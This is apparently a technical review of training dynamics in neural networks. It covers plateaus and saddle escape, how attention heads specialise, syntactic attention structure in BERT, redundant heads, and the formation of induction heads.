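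$$\tau=\frac{\pi}{2K}\,(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2}.$$

For three units, $\tau\approx21.7$. With their learning rate of 0.1, each such step takes about 217 examples per input.

The very long plateau in their example comes partly from the starting values. They drew the initial overlaps from between 0 and $10^{-12}$, although they note that random weights give overlaps of order $1/\sqrt N$. An overlap of $10^{-12}$ would therefore need around $10^{24}$ inputs. Growing from $10^{-12}$ to 0.1 takes 25 factors of $e$, or about 5,500 examples per input. With 1,000 inputs, a typical random overlap is about 0.03, and growing from there to 0.1 takes only about 250. (These estimates leave out the time the student needs to reach the plateau.)

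But plateaus do occur from random starts. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada simulated networks with two hidden units and 1,000 inputs, starting from independent random weights. The students still approached the symmetric saddle and lingered there, much as the theory for infinitely many inputs predicts. The plateau was longer when the teacher's units were more similar. Its length grew roughly as the inverse cube of the angle between them, so halving the angle made it about eight times as long. Units that have to learn similar functions gain little from a small difference between them, which makes $c$ small.

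Biehl and colleagues trace these plateaus to the same symmetry as the phase transitions they calculated for networks in equilibrium. Their explanation of why two units behave differently from three or more also shows a limit of the equation for $u$. With two units, swapping the overlap $R$ (with a unit's own teacher counterpart) and the overlap $S$ (with the other one) just relabels the network. With three or more, the swap produces a different network, so even powers of the difference between $R$ and $S$ can appear and the transition becomes first-order. This affects the end of the escape from the plateau but not the early exponential growth.

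A network with more units can also stay unspecialised for longer than necessary. For a large number of hidden units $K$, Biehl and colleagues found that the specialised solution becomes more probable at about 69 on their scale of examples per weight, but the unspecialised one remains locally stable up to $4\pi K$, or about 151 for twelve units. Greater width doesn't remove the symmetric plateau either. In *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025), networks with ten hidden units and with a million follow the same error curve once they pass the critical amount of data.

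When the student has more units than the teacher, breaking the symmetry doesn't necessarily make every unit different. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) describes a student with four units and a teacher with two. Two of the student's units copied the first teacher unit, and the remaining two copied the second. Several heads in a language model might likewise learn the same function.

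The length of the plateau depends partly on the training method. Inoue and colleagues compared ordinary gradient descent with natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the network's predictions. With a small enough learning rate, natural gradient descent avoided the saddle and showed almost no plateau, however similar the teacher's units were. Vicente and Caticha (1997), in *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks*, derived a learning rule that maximises the average reduction in error from each example. The rule greatly shortened the plateau by amplifying small differences between units. It uses the overlaps with the teacher, which are unknown in practice, so it shows what is possible but isn't a practical method.

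### One escape after another

In the committee machine, all the units specialise at about the same time. A network can also leave one plateau and then reach another. The classic example is a linear network, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear function between them. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) solved the learning dynamics of such networks for certain starting weights.

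Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The task then splits into modes, each of which links one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output with a strength $s$. If the starting weights line up with these modes and are the same size in both layers, the modes don't interact. Each behaves like the two-weight network, with a target of $s$ instead of 1. The strength $p$ that the network has learned so far follows

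$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p\,(s-p),$$

and the time it takes to go from $p_0$ to $p_f$ is

$$t=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{p_f\,(s-p_0)}{p_0\,(s-p_f)} .$$

Apart from the logarithm, the learning time is inversely proportional to the strength of the mode. Take two modes with strengths 3 and 1, both starting at $p_0=10^{-6}$. The stronger one is half learned at time 2.49 and the weaker one at time 6.91. With a loss of half the sum of the squared errors in the two strengths, training goes like this:

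| Time | Strong mode (target 3) | Weak mode (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.0001 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 2.869 | 0.0004 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3.000 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3.000 | 0.022 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 3.000 | 0.140 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 3.000 | 0.546 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 3.000 | 0.899 | 0.01 |

Between times 3 and 5 the loss falls by only 0.03, while the weak mode grows more than fiftyfold. The network is then near a second saddle point, where it has learned the strong mode completely and the weak one hardly at all. This pattern, called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, occurs only when the modes' strengths are well separated. If the strengths were 1.1 and 1, the modes would be half learned at times 6.3 and 6.9, and the two drops in loss would merge into one.

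Linear networks show successive plateaus but are a poor model of specialisation. Zhang and colleagues proved that, from small random weights, every hidden unit first turns towards the strongest mode. The later modes are also spread over many units, so individual units don't specialise in separate modes.

### Recruiting one head at a time

Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to ReLU networks, convolutional networks and attention by comparing wide networks with narrow ones. A network with one hidden unit has zero gradient at its best possible solution. If we replace that unit with two copies, each with half the output weight, the output doesn't change, and the gradients, which are proportional to the old ones, are still zero. The narrow network's best solution is therefore a critical point of the wide network, and usually a saddle, because the wide network could do better if the copies differed.

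Repeating this with more units gives a nested series of saddles. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues studied, the network moved from saddle to saddle along the invariant manifolds, using more units each time. These saddles differed slightly from the ones in the copying construction, in that they had units with weights near zero, or units that were multiples or combinations of one another.

For attention, they analysed linear attention, a simplified version without the softmax. The early growth of a head depends on products of its own weights, and a small lead over other heads widens. The simplest equation with this property is $dv/dt=v^2$, which has the same form as the early growth in the network that Ren and colleagues analysed.

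If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008, the second is still at 0.038 when the first reaches 1 at time 99. The first head's lead has grown from 25 percent to 26-fold. If both start ten times smaller, the second head is only at 0.004 when the first reaches 1. In a real network, the first head stops growing when it has learned what it can, because that part of the error is gone. The loss then levels off until the next head is large enough to reduce it further.

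This gives linear attention a different response to some changes from that of a linear network, and the simulations by Zhang and colleagues confirmed the differences:

| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons or heads | Hardly any effect | Shorter plateaus |
| All modes equally strong | Only the first plateau remains | Plateaus shorten but remain |

More heads help because they provide more random starting values, which makes the gaps between the leading values smaller. In a linear network, the gaps between plateaus come from the data, so extra neurons make little difference.

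The argument that heads become active one at a time doesn't automatically apply to ordinary softmax attention, because it requires a unit with zero weights to output nothing. A softmax head whose query and key weights are zero still spreads its attention evenly over every position and averages the text. Exact calculations for simplified softmax heads, such as those in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, have to treat this case separately. The earlier proof that identical heads stay identical does hold for softmax heads.

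Not all nonlinear networks go through a series of saddles either. Zhang and colleagues found that two-layer networks with the S-shaped tanh function begin much like linear networks, with all units aligned, but then probably don't approach the next saddle. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, studied deeper networks with smooth nonlinear functions and a single output. They proved that when the target has several features already correlated with the inputs, all of them begin to grow together in the first escape. A network can therefore have a long initial plateau without learning its features one by one.

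The choice of optimiser also affects the order in which heads and modes are learned. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) examined Muon, an optimiser used to train recent language models, including DeepSeek-V4. Muon adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that it has about the same size in every direction it affects. They proved that, with a simplified version of Muon, linear attention learns all its heads at the same time and rate, without passing through saddle points. In a linear network, the simplified method reverses the usual order. The time to learn a mode is proportional to $\sqrt s$, so the network in the example above would finish learning the weak mode first.

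The proof for attention assumes that the starting weights already line up with the structure of the data, but an experiment with the full Muon optimiser is consistent with it. Dragutinović and colleagues trained two-layer softmax transformers, with two heads per layer, to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the model learned to rely mostly on one head and continued sequences with a step of −2, which was absent from the training data, almost as well as those with a step of 2. The model trained with Muon used its heads more equally and did badly on steps of −2. This is one small task, but it suggests that learning heads in sequence can affect what a model learns as well as when it learns it.

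### Random weights and large weights

Engineers draw a real network's initial weights at random, so its heads differ from the first step. One could object that this leaves no symmetry to break.

The usual reply is that the heads differ in ways that don't matter yet. In a space with $N$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt N$. The vectors in Pythia 160M have 768 dimensions, so the cosine is about 0.036. If a feature of the text corresponds to one direction in this space, a random weight vector is almost at right angles to it, with a squared cosine of about 0.0013. All the heads therefore overlap almost equally little with useful features, even though their individual weights have nothing in common.

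The length of the resulting plateau depends on how the overlap grows. Among 144 random directions, one for each head in the model, the best-aligned typically has a cosine of about 0.1. With exponential growth at $c=0.1$, a difference of 0.1 takes 23 units of time to reach the halfway point and the rise takes 22, so there is hardly a plateau. But in the network that Ren and colleagues analysed, the growth rate increases with the overlap. Their early equation, with a strength of 1, gives a wait of 96 for a typical direction and only 12 for the best-aligned one. Small random overlaps can therefore both cause a long delay and put one head clearly ahead of the others, but only when a small initial overlap gives the head very little training signal.

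The reply also assumes that the initial weights are small enough for the network to begin near a saddle or an invariant manifold. Zhang and colleagues found that larger random weights shorten the plateaus, and that networks with large random weights generally don't show saddle-to-saddle dynamics. In the extreme case, called lazy training, the weights barely move from their starting values and the loss decays smoothly. But when Zhang and colleagues started a linear network from large weights that used only a few modes, the loss fell quickly at first and then still went through plateaus. Whether plateaus appear depends on how close the weights are to a region where the network is effectively narrow.

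The time a deep network takes to escape the first saddle depends more on how many layers start with small weights than on the total number of layers. Rawal and DeWeese set the weights of the first $r$ layers to a small scale $\varepsilon$ and gave the remaining layers ordinary-sized weights. Ignoring constant factors, the escape time doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$ when $r=1$, grows as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ when $r=2$, and grows as $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ when $r$ is 3 or more. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, that gives 4.6 when $r=2$, 100 when $r=3$ and 10,000 when $r=4$. A modest change to the starting weights could therefore turn a barely visible plateau into one that lasts longer than the whole training run.

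There is still a gap between the theory and language models. A head's small overlap with a feature doesn't prove that the head is near a saddle, because its gradient could still be large in other directions. The features also change as earlier layers learn. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on initial scale used linear networks and linear attention, not transformers trained on text.

The measurements of L8H9 don't fit the simplest version of the escape. Its push against the score for "John" about doubled between steps 1,000 and 2,000, from 0.016 to 0.034, and then grew 39-fold in the next thousand steps. At the earlier rate, that growth would have taken more than five thousand steps. The learning rate was still rising during part of the first interval, but not by enough to explain a fivefold difference in the growth rate. Growth that speeds up as the head improves would fit better, as would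 a change in an earlier layer that gave the head new information to use. The two early values are small and may be mostly noise, so they aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

A more direct test would be to train the same small language model several times, changing only the scale of the initial query and key weights, and save checkpoints every few steps. If heads specialise by escaping from a symmetric state, smaller initial weights should delay the start of the change much more than they affect how long it takes.

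### Breaking a symmetry on purpose

Designers can also remove a symmetry from the architecture before training starts. In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) broke the rotational symmetry inside each head. They added untrained random vectors to the queries and values, drawing new ones for every batch with a fixed average. For the queries, this average is 0.5 in every coordinate. It singles out one direction, so rotations that change that direction are no longer symmetries of the head.

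They were motivated by an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which moves through weight space like a ball rolling without friction. As in physics, rotational symmetry means that the optimiser conserves angular momentum, so some of its fixed energy can go into rotating the queries and keys without lowering the loss. A preferred direction breaks the symmetry, so angular momentum is no longer conserved.

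They tested the change in transformers with 124 million weights, trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the lower loss from two random seeds for each optimiser:

| Optimiser | Ordinary attention | Rotation symmetry broken | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 | −0.58 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 | −0.17 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 | −0.16 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 | +0.15 |

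AdamW, the usual choice for language models, did worse. It rescales each weight separately, so its updates already depend on the coordinate axes and have no rotational symmetry to break. The gain for ECD was consistent, averaging 0.49 over four seeds in a slightly different version of the experiment.

The models also learned to use the preferred direction. A token whose key points along it gets more attention from every query. In one head of a model trained with ECD, the tokens with the best-aligned keys included "Considering", "Given" and "Assuming", while the keys of word fragments such as "oll" and "arn" pointed the opposite way. Accuracy on a set of logic puzzles rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points over twelve comparisons, but the standard deviation was 8.8 points, and Silverstein and colleagues do not consider the gain statistically significant.

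None of this tests whether breaking permutation symmetry helps heads to specialise. The average vector is the same in every head, so it doesn't favour one head over another. To break permutation symmetry, a designer would have to give each head a different fixed vector from the start. The benefit to ECD also depended heavily on the activation function in the feed-forward blocks. The models in the table used one with trainable slopes. When Silverstein and colleagues replaced it with GELU, a more common choice, breaking the symmetry lowered the loss by only 0.03. The GELU models with ordinary attention had already reached a loss of 3.17, lower than any in the table.

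## What makes a head specialised, and the case of grammar in BERT

Two heads that started out alike can come to differ without either becoming specialised. A specialised head has a function that helps the model predict, and the other heads don't all share that function. People often infer specialisation from a plot of a head's attention, but the plot can't establish this much. A head might link every verb to its subject while its output makes no difference to the predictions, or several other heads might do the same job equally well. The three claims need different evidence:

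| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The head has a distinctive attention pattern | Its attention matches some relation in the text better than a simple rule does |
| The pattern does useful work | Redirecting the attention, or removing the head, damages a particular ability |
| The other heads don't all do the same work | The ability depends on this head even when the others could compensate |

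### Patterns with and without a function

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, looked for grammatical patterns in the encoder of a translation model, the part that reads the source sentence. They counted how often each head's strongest attention linked two words in a given grammatical relation. As a baseline, they used a rule that always picks the same relative position, such as the next word. For a model that translates English into Russian, the results included:

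| Relation | Best head | Best fixed position |
|---|---|---|
| From a verb to its object | 78% | 41% |
| From a verb to its subject | 45% | 35% |
| From a noun to its adjective | 74% | 72% |

The best head for objects clearly follows more than word order. The best head for adjectives could just be looking at the previous word.

BERT has similar heads. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, found some heads that tracked particular relations well, but none that recovered the grammar of whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reached much the same conclusion and noted that for many relations even the best head barely beat a simple rule.

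Some heads have a very distinctive attention pattern but do almost nothing. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to attend to some token even when none is useful. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the model's internal vectors. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such heads as dumping grounds for surplus attention and uses them to decide which heads to prune.

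Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 14 language models for inactive heads. On average, they could switch off more than 12 percent of the heads, chosen separately for each input, and keep accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1 percent of the original. The size of a head's output identified inactive heads better than its attention pattern did.

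### Redundant heads

A head can also do useful work even if removing it barely changes the model's output. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the log-odds of the right word, which would be zero without them. With both heads, the word's probability is 99.8 percent. Removing one head lowers it only to 95.3 percent, but removing both lowers it to 50 percent. An experimenter who removes heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

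Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found this pattern on a large scale. They removed each of the 96 encoder heads of an English-to-French translation model in turn. Only eight removals significantly changed its BLEU score, a measure of how closely translations match human ones, and four of those improved it. But when they removed many heads at once from across the model, translation quality started to fall after about 20 percent were gone. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, performance started to fall after about 40 percent were gone.

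Heads came to differ in importance during training. Michel and colleagues repeated the pruning on a smaller German-to-English model after each pass through the data. In the first two passes, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads they removed, even though they removed the apparently least important ones first. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40 percent of the heads and keep 85 to 90 percent of the BLEU score. We would expect this if interchangeable heads gradually take on different roles, although one measurement per pass can't show how abruptly it happens.

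Voita and colleagues pruned more aggressively by letting the model adapt. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, then continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from their English-to-Russian model lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15. Heads that tracked grammar or neighbouring words were pruned last, which is evidence that these patterns are useful for translation. As more heads were removed, some that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations too, so a function can move to another head if training continues.

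The spare heads may still be useful during training. Voita and colleagues trained models from scratch with as few heads in each layer as the pruned models, and these did worse. In the most heavily pruned case, the model trained from scratch scored 28.41, the pruned model 28.90 and the full model 29.6. Extra heads may have helped by speeding up learning, as they did in the linear attention models of Zhang and colleagues.

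Other heads can compensate for a removed head even without further training. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a backup head in GPT-2, an early next-token model, using the same kind of repeated-name sentences as Dahiya and Blondin. In the intact model, this head adds only 0.07 to the score for the right name relative to the wrong one. Removing the heads that normally supply the name raised its contribution to 0.21. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar but incomplete backup for many heads in the later layers of Pythia 1B on ordinary text. A small effect from removing one head therefore doesn't show that the head was idle.

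In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) redirected heads instead of removing them. The small version of GPT-2 has four heads that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", Timkey and Linzen forced all four to attend from the verb to "bed", then compared the probabilities of "blooming" and "made". They scaled the result so that 1 matches a sentence about the flower alone and 0 matches one about the bed alone. The average score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject.

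They also compared the four subject heads with random sets of four other heads. On this measure, the random sets had the larger effect in 12 percent of simulations, too often to show that the subject heads are special. On a second measure, which uses the probabilities of all possible next words, the random sets had the larger effect in 3.5 percent. The test used only 48 sentences, which may partly explain the mixed result.

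Timkey and Linzen suggest that the effect may be weak because other parts of the network carry the same information, or because the heads mattered more earlier in training. GPT-2 has no public training checkpoints with which to test the second explanation. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* comes closer to a test by changing BERT's attention during training and observing what the model then failed to learn.

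### How to score grammatical attention

Syntactic attention structure (SAS) refers to heads whose strongest attention links a word to its grammatical neighbours. In dependency grammar, every word except the main one attaches to a parent. In "The bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of both "bird" and "nests" is "builds".

Let $\alpha^h_{ij}$ be the attention that head $h$ pays from word $i$ to word $j$. The head's guess for the parent of word $i$ is the word with the strongest link to it in either direction:

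$$f_h(i)=\arg\max_{j\neq i}\;\max\left(\alpha^h_{ij},\,\alpha^h_{ji}\right).$$

For each grammatical relation, the researchers select the head that most often predicts the correct parent. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of all words for which the head selected for their relation predicts the correct parent. If the best head for articles is right for 900 of 1,000 words and the best head for objects is right for 400 of 500, the UAS over these two relations is 1,300 out of 1,500, or 87 percent.

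UAS measures attention patterns rather than parsing ability, because someone has to supply the relation before the method can select a head. It also doesn't correct for word order. A head that always attends to the next word would do well on adjectives, as the baseline of Voita and colleagues shows, so a rise in UAS could partly reflect heads learning to attend to adjacent words.

### Several changes inside one drop

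The researchers trained BERT-Base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on books and English Wikipedia with three random seeds. In every run, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Unlike the jump in L8H9's attention, this drop is easy to see in the ordinary loss curve, but the curve does not show that several things changed at different times during the drop.

UAS rose sharply at the start of the drop in loss, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. The researchers call the start of this rise the structure onset. Grammatical ability rose later, at what they call the capabilities onset.

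They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of 67 tests with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. In one pair, "These patients do respect themselves" is correct and "These patients do respect himself" is not. A masked model doesn't directly give the probability of a sentence, so the researchers hid one token at a time and added up the log probabilities of the originals:

$$\mathrm{PLL}(x)=\sum_i \log P(x_i\mid \text{all the other tokens}).$$

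The model is right if the correct sentence has the higher score, so guessing gives 50 percent.

Around the structure onset, BERT also became much better at filling gaps in short phrases. The intrinsic dimension of its internal vectors, an estimate of how many numbers are needed to describe their variation, declined for most of training but rose between the two onsets. Performance on some BLiMP tests dropped at the structure onset before it improved.

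The learning-rate warm-up ended at step 10,000, too early to explain these changes. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain them either, because they also appeared in two continuous metrics, the average attention on grammatical neighbours and the relative probability of the correct sentence in each BLiMP pair.

The order of events suggests that the attention structure helps the model learn grammar, but something else could cause both. Across 25 fully trained BERT models with different seeds, UAS did not correlate significantly with either BLiMP accuracy or loss. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) similarly reports that the syntactic information that probes can recover from different models' internal vectors does not explain their BLiMP scores. But the 25 BERT models may all have had enough of the structure by the end of training for small differences not to matter.

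### Suppressing and promoting the structure

To test for a causal link, the researchers added a term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{MLM}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\left(\max_h\alpha^h_{ij}+\max_h\alpha^h_{ji}\right).$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is BERT's ordinary loss, the sum covers all pairs of grammatical neighbours, and each maximum is over every head in every layer. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between neighbours, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. If the strongest attention between "ugly" and "nests" is 0.6 in one direction and 0.3 in the other, and $\lambda=0.001$, the pair adds 0.0009 to the loss. A passage with 400 such pairs would add 0.36.

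The researchers trained three runs with each setting. The loss in the table leaves out the added term, so the models are comparable:

| Training | Loss at step 100,000 | BLiMP at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | BLiMP at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
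| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Permanent suppression removed the spike in UAS and the later jump in BLiMP accuracy, and it increased the loss by about 0.2. Promotion gave early gains but eventually raised the loss even more than suppression did, although BLiMP accuracy held up. More grammatical attention therefore does not always improve prediction.

The scores support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. The suppressed models had 71 percent of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing at step 100,000 and 48 percent at step 300,000. The size of the gap in BLiMP accuracy is uncertain, because each setting had only three runs and the gap is slightly less than twice its standard error at both steps. The researchers accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some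 grammatical abilities.

### A competing strategy

The suppressed models' loss also dropped abruptly, starting at around step 6,000, long before the drop in ordinary training. For a while, these models did better than the ordinary ones. The researchers infer that suppression let the models learn another strategy, which competes with the grammatical one.

They think this strategy uses words from a wide stretch of text, mostly ignoring their order. To check, they hid one token in passages of different lengths. The suppressed models first improved on long passages and then, in separate jumps, on shorter and shorter ones. Their attention also depended less on how close two words were. The average loss fell smoothly during these jumps, so they are an example of hidden breakthroughs in BERT.

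In ordinary training, the improvements at different lengths seemed to happen at the same time, which could help explain why the drop was so visible. But the checkpoints were further apart by that stage, so some of the improvements may only look simultaneous.

Because of this competition, the researchers tried suppressing the structure briefly. When they removed the penalty after 3,000 steps, UAS rose earlier and further than in ordinary training. The loss was 0.02 lower at step 100,000, but the advantage had disappeared by step 300,000, so brief suppression sped up training without improving the final model.

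Longer suppression was harmful. The later the researchers removed the penalty, the later and smaller the spike in UAS was, until it eventually vanished. Removing the penalty around step 6,000, in the middle of the other strategy's rapid improvement, produced models that did worse on every measure than those in which the penalty ended earlier or later. The pattern was the same when the researchers gave every model exactly 50,000 steps without the penalty, so a shortage of time to recover doesn't explain it.

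These results resemble a critical period, a window after which a network can no longer easily learn something. The researchers propose this in their introduction but are more cautious in the appendices. They note there that models learned the suppressed behaviour as soon as the penalty allowed it, which is not how a critical period works, and that the effect did not last in longer training. Their long-run comparison covers only the models with 3,000 steps of suppression, so it does not show whether the models that missed the spike could recover with much more training.

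### What the experiment proves about cause

The researchers changed the training objective and grammatical ability changed with it, so the link is more than a correlation. They also shifted the structure onset to different times, and the capabilities onset still came after it, which makes a coincidence of timing unlikely.

It is less certain that the effects came from suppressing grammatical attention specifically. Many grammatically related words are also adjacent, so penalising attention between them discourages attention to nearby words in general, and the suppressed models did attend less to nearby words. Their BLiMP scores might have fallen partly because they lost this local context. A useful control would penalise attention between words that are equally close but grammatically unrelated. The researchers acknowledge that their penalty may affect something closely associated with SAS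 instead of SAS itself.

The experiment also doesn't test whether the heads need to divide the work. The penalty depends on the strongest attention from any head, so it would be the same if one head tracked every relation or all the heads had identical patterns. UAS has the same limitation, because one head could be the best for several relations. The evidence that heads divide the work comes from studies of individual heads, such as Htut and colleagues' finding that no single head tracks all of grammar.

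Even if a model needs a structure during training, it may not use it once trained. Timkey and Linzen's results suggest that GPT-2 hardly depends on its subject heads. In contrast, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying three heads in Pythia 1B improved its accuracy on sentences with filler-gap dependencies, or left it unchanged where it was already near its maximum. An example of such a sentence is "What did she buy?", where "what" is the object of "buy". Some heads in finished models therefore do grammatical work, but a clear attention pattern is not enough to identify them.

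### Growing the dataset instead of the training time

In ordinary training, a model at a later checkpoint has trained for more steps and on more text. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two by training BERT-Small, which has four layers of eight heads, on fixed datasets of different sizes. The smallest had 1,000 sequences, and the others ranged from 3,000 to 60,000 in steps of 3,000. Each sequence had 128 tokens, and the same tokens stayed hidden on every pass, so repeating the data didn't create new prediction tasks.

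For each size, they trained five seeds for 10,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, and used the one with the lowest loss on 2,048 separate sequences. Runs on the smallest dataset went through it about 2,560 times, and runs on the largest about 43 times.

Catteau and colleagues plot the attachment scores but do not tabulate them. The score stayed low with small datasets, then rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, together with an abrupt change in the learning curves. The scores for the four most common relations, including articles and subjects, all rose at about the same dataset size, which suggests that the model acquires these relations together.

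For their main score, Catteau and colleagues choose one head for all relations combined. The score in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* is calculated differently, so the two studies' values aren't comparable. Because a single head rarely tracks all of grammar, the separate scores for each relation are a better guide to specialisation.

The largest dataset contains about 7.7 million tokens. By step 20,000, BERT-Base had processed about 2.6 billion, more than 300 times as many. So a shortage of text probably didn't cause the long wait in ordinary training, unless the larger model needs far more data to develop the same structure.

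The sharp rise with dataset size could still come from a sharp change during training. Models trained on small datasets soon begin to memorise them, so their loss on new text reaches its lowest point early. Suppose the structure appears at step 3,000 regardless of dataset size. If the checkpoint with the lowest loss comes at step 2,500 for one dataset and at step 3,500 for a slightly larger one, only the second selected model will have the structure.

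Catteau and colleagues have evidence against this simple version. They also tracked models throughout 15,000 steps of training on 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences. Only sufficiently large datasets produced the drop in loss that accompanies the attention structure. Models with too little data overfitted early and didn't develop the structure later. The sharp rise with dataset size also appeared at four learning rates, with two seeds each. But they note that the choice of checkpoint makes the critical dataset size depend on the learning rate, so it isn't purely a property of the data.

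They interpret the rise as a sign of a phase transition in the strict sense, because specialisation is such a transition in a simplified attention model that they analyse mathematically. They acknowledge that experiments on finite networks can't establish this, and they tested only one model size.

The scores varied most across seeds at dataset sizes near the one where the structure appeared. Five seeds per size are too few to show whether the results formed one wide cluster or two. Knowing this would help distinguish a second-order transition from a first-order one.

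## Induction heads: a visible change and its hidden parts

Early in training, when their induction heads form, next-token models also go through a change large enough to see in the ordinary loss curve. Researchers know how the finished mechanism works, so they can examine its parts separately and check whether each changes as abruptly as the whole.

### Two heads and a repeated sequence

Take the sequence A B C A B. If the text is repeating itself, C comes next. Predicting it takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the vector:

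| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing |
| 2 | B | "follows A" |
| 3 | C | "follows B" |
| 4 | A | "follows C" |
| 5 | B | "follows A" |

At position 5 the current token is B, so the induction head's query matches keys that contain "follows B". Only position 3 has such a key, so the head attends there, reads C from the value, and raises C's score. The same steps work for any tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in the training data.

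A single ordinary head can't do this. Its attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions, and before any other head has acted, the vector at position 3 contains C but no information about the B before it. One-layer models therefore don't form induction heads. GPT-2 may also use a second method. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

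Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the standard account in two-layer models and described the results in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with a rule that always picks the previous token kept 99 percent of the head's reduction in loss. A simple matching rule kept only about 65 percent of the induction head's reduction, so real induction heads do somewhat more than the table shows. Also matching on the last two tokens added another 10 percent.

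To find these heads, researchers feed the model $n$ random tokens followed by the same $n$ tokens again, usually with $n=50$. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it the first time:

$$\text{prefix-matching score}=\frac1n\sum_{t=n+1}^{2n}A_{t,\,t-n+1}.$$

A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. An induction head must also raise the score of the token it attends to. Some heads in the larger models that Olsson and colleagues studied match prefixes well but lower that score, much as L8H9 does with repeated names.

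The in-context learning score measures the whole model. It is the average loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the average loss on the 50th, so it is negative if the model benefits from the extra text. A score of −0.4 means that the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50.

### A bump in the loss, and smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion weights. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the benefit from extra text rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and then stayed there for the rest of training. Prefix-matching scores shot up in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump, a stretch where it fell more steeply than just before or after. One-layer models showed none of this. (The paper's technical details put the change somewhat earlier in the small models, at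 1 to 3 billion tokens.)

The timing is less precise than the token counts suggest. The large models had only about 15 checkpoints, each at twice as many steps as the one before, so the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is only as wide as the gap between two consecutive checkpoints. The small models had 200 evenly spaced checkpoints, but their learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which falls inside their window. The learning-rate schedule can't be the whole explanation, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and didn't show the change.

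Two things that happen together may also have a common cause. Perhaps models learn at this point to combine information across layers, which would help induction heads and many other mechanisms at once. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. Their best evidence on cause comes from a small change to the architecture, in which each head uses a "smeared" key that mixes the key at a position with the one before it:

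$$\tilde k_s=\sigma\,k_s+(1-\sigma)\,k_{s-1}.$$

The model learns the mixing weight $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. At position 3 in the example, the smeared key contains part of B's key as well as C's, so a single head can use a query that matches B's key to attend to C, without relying on an earlier layer.

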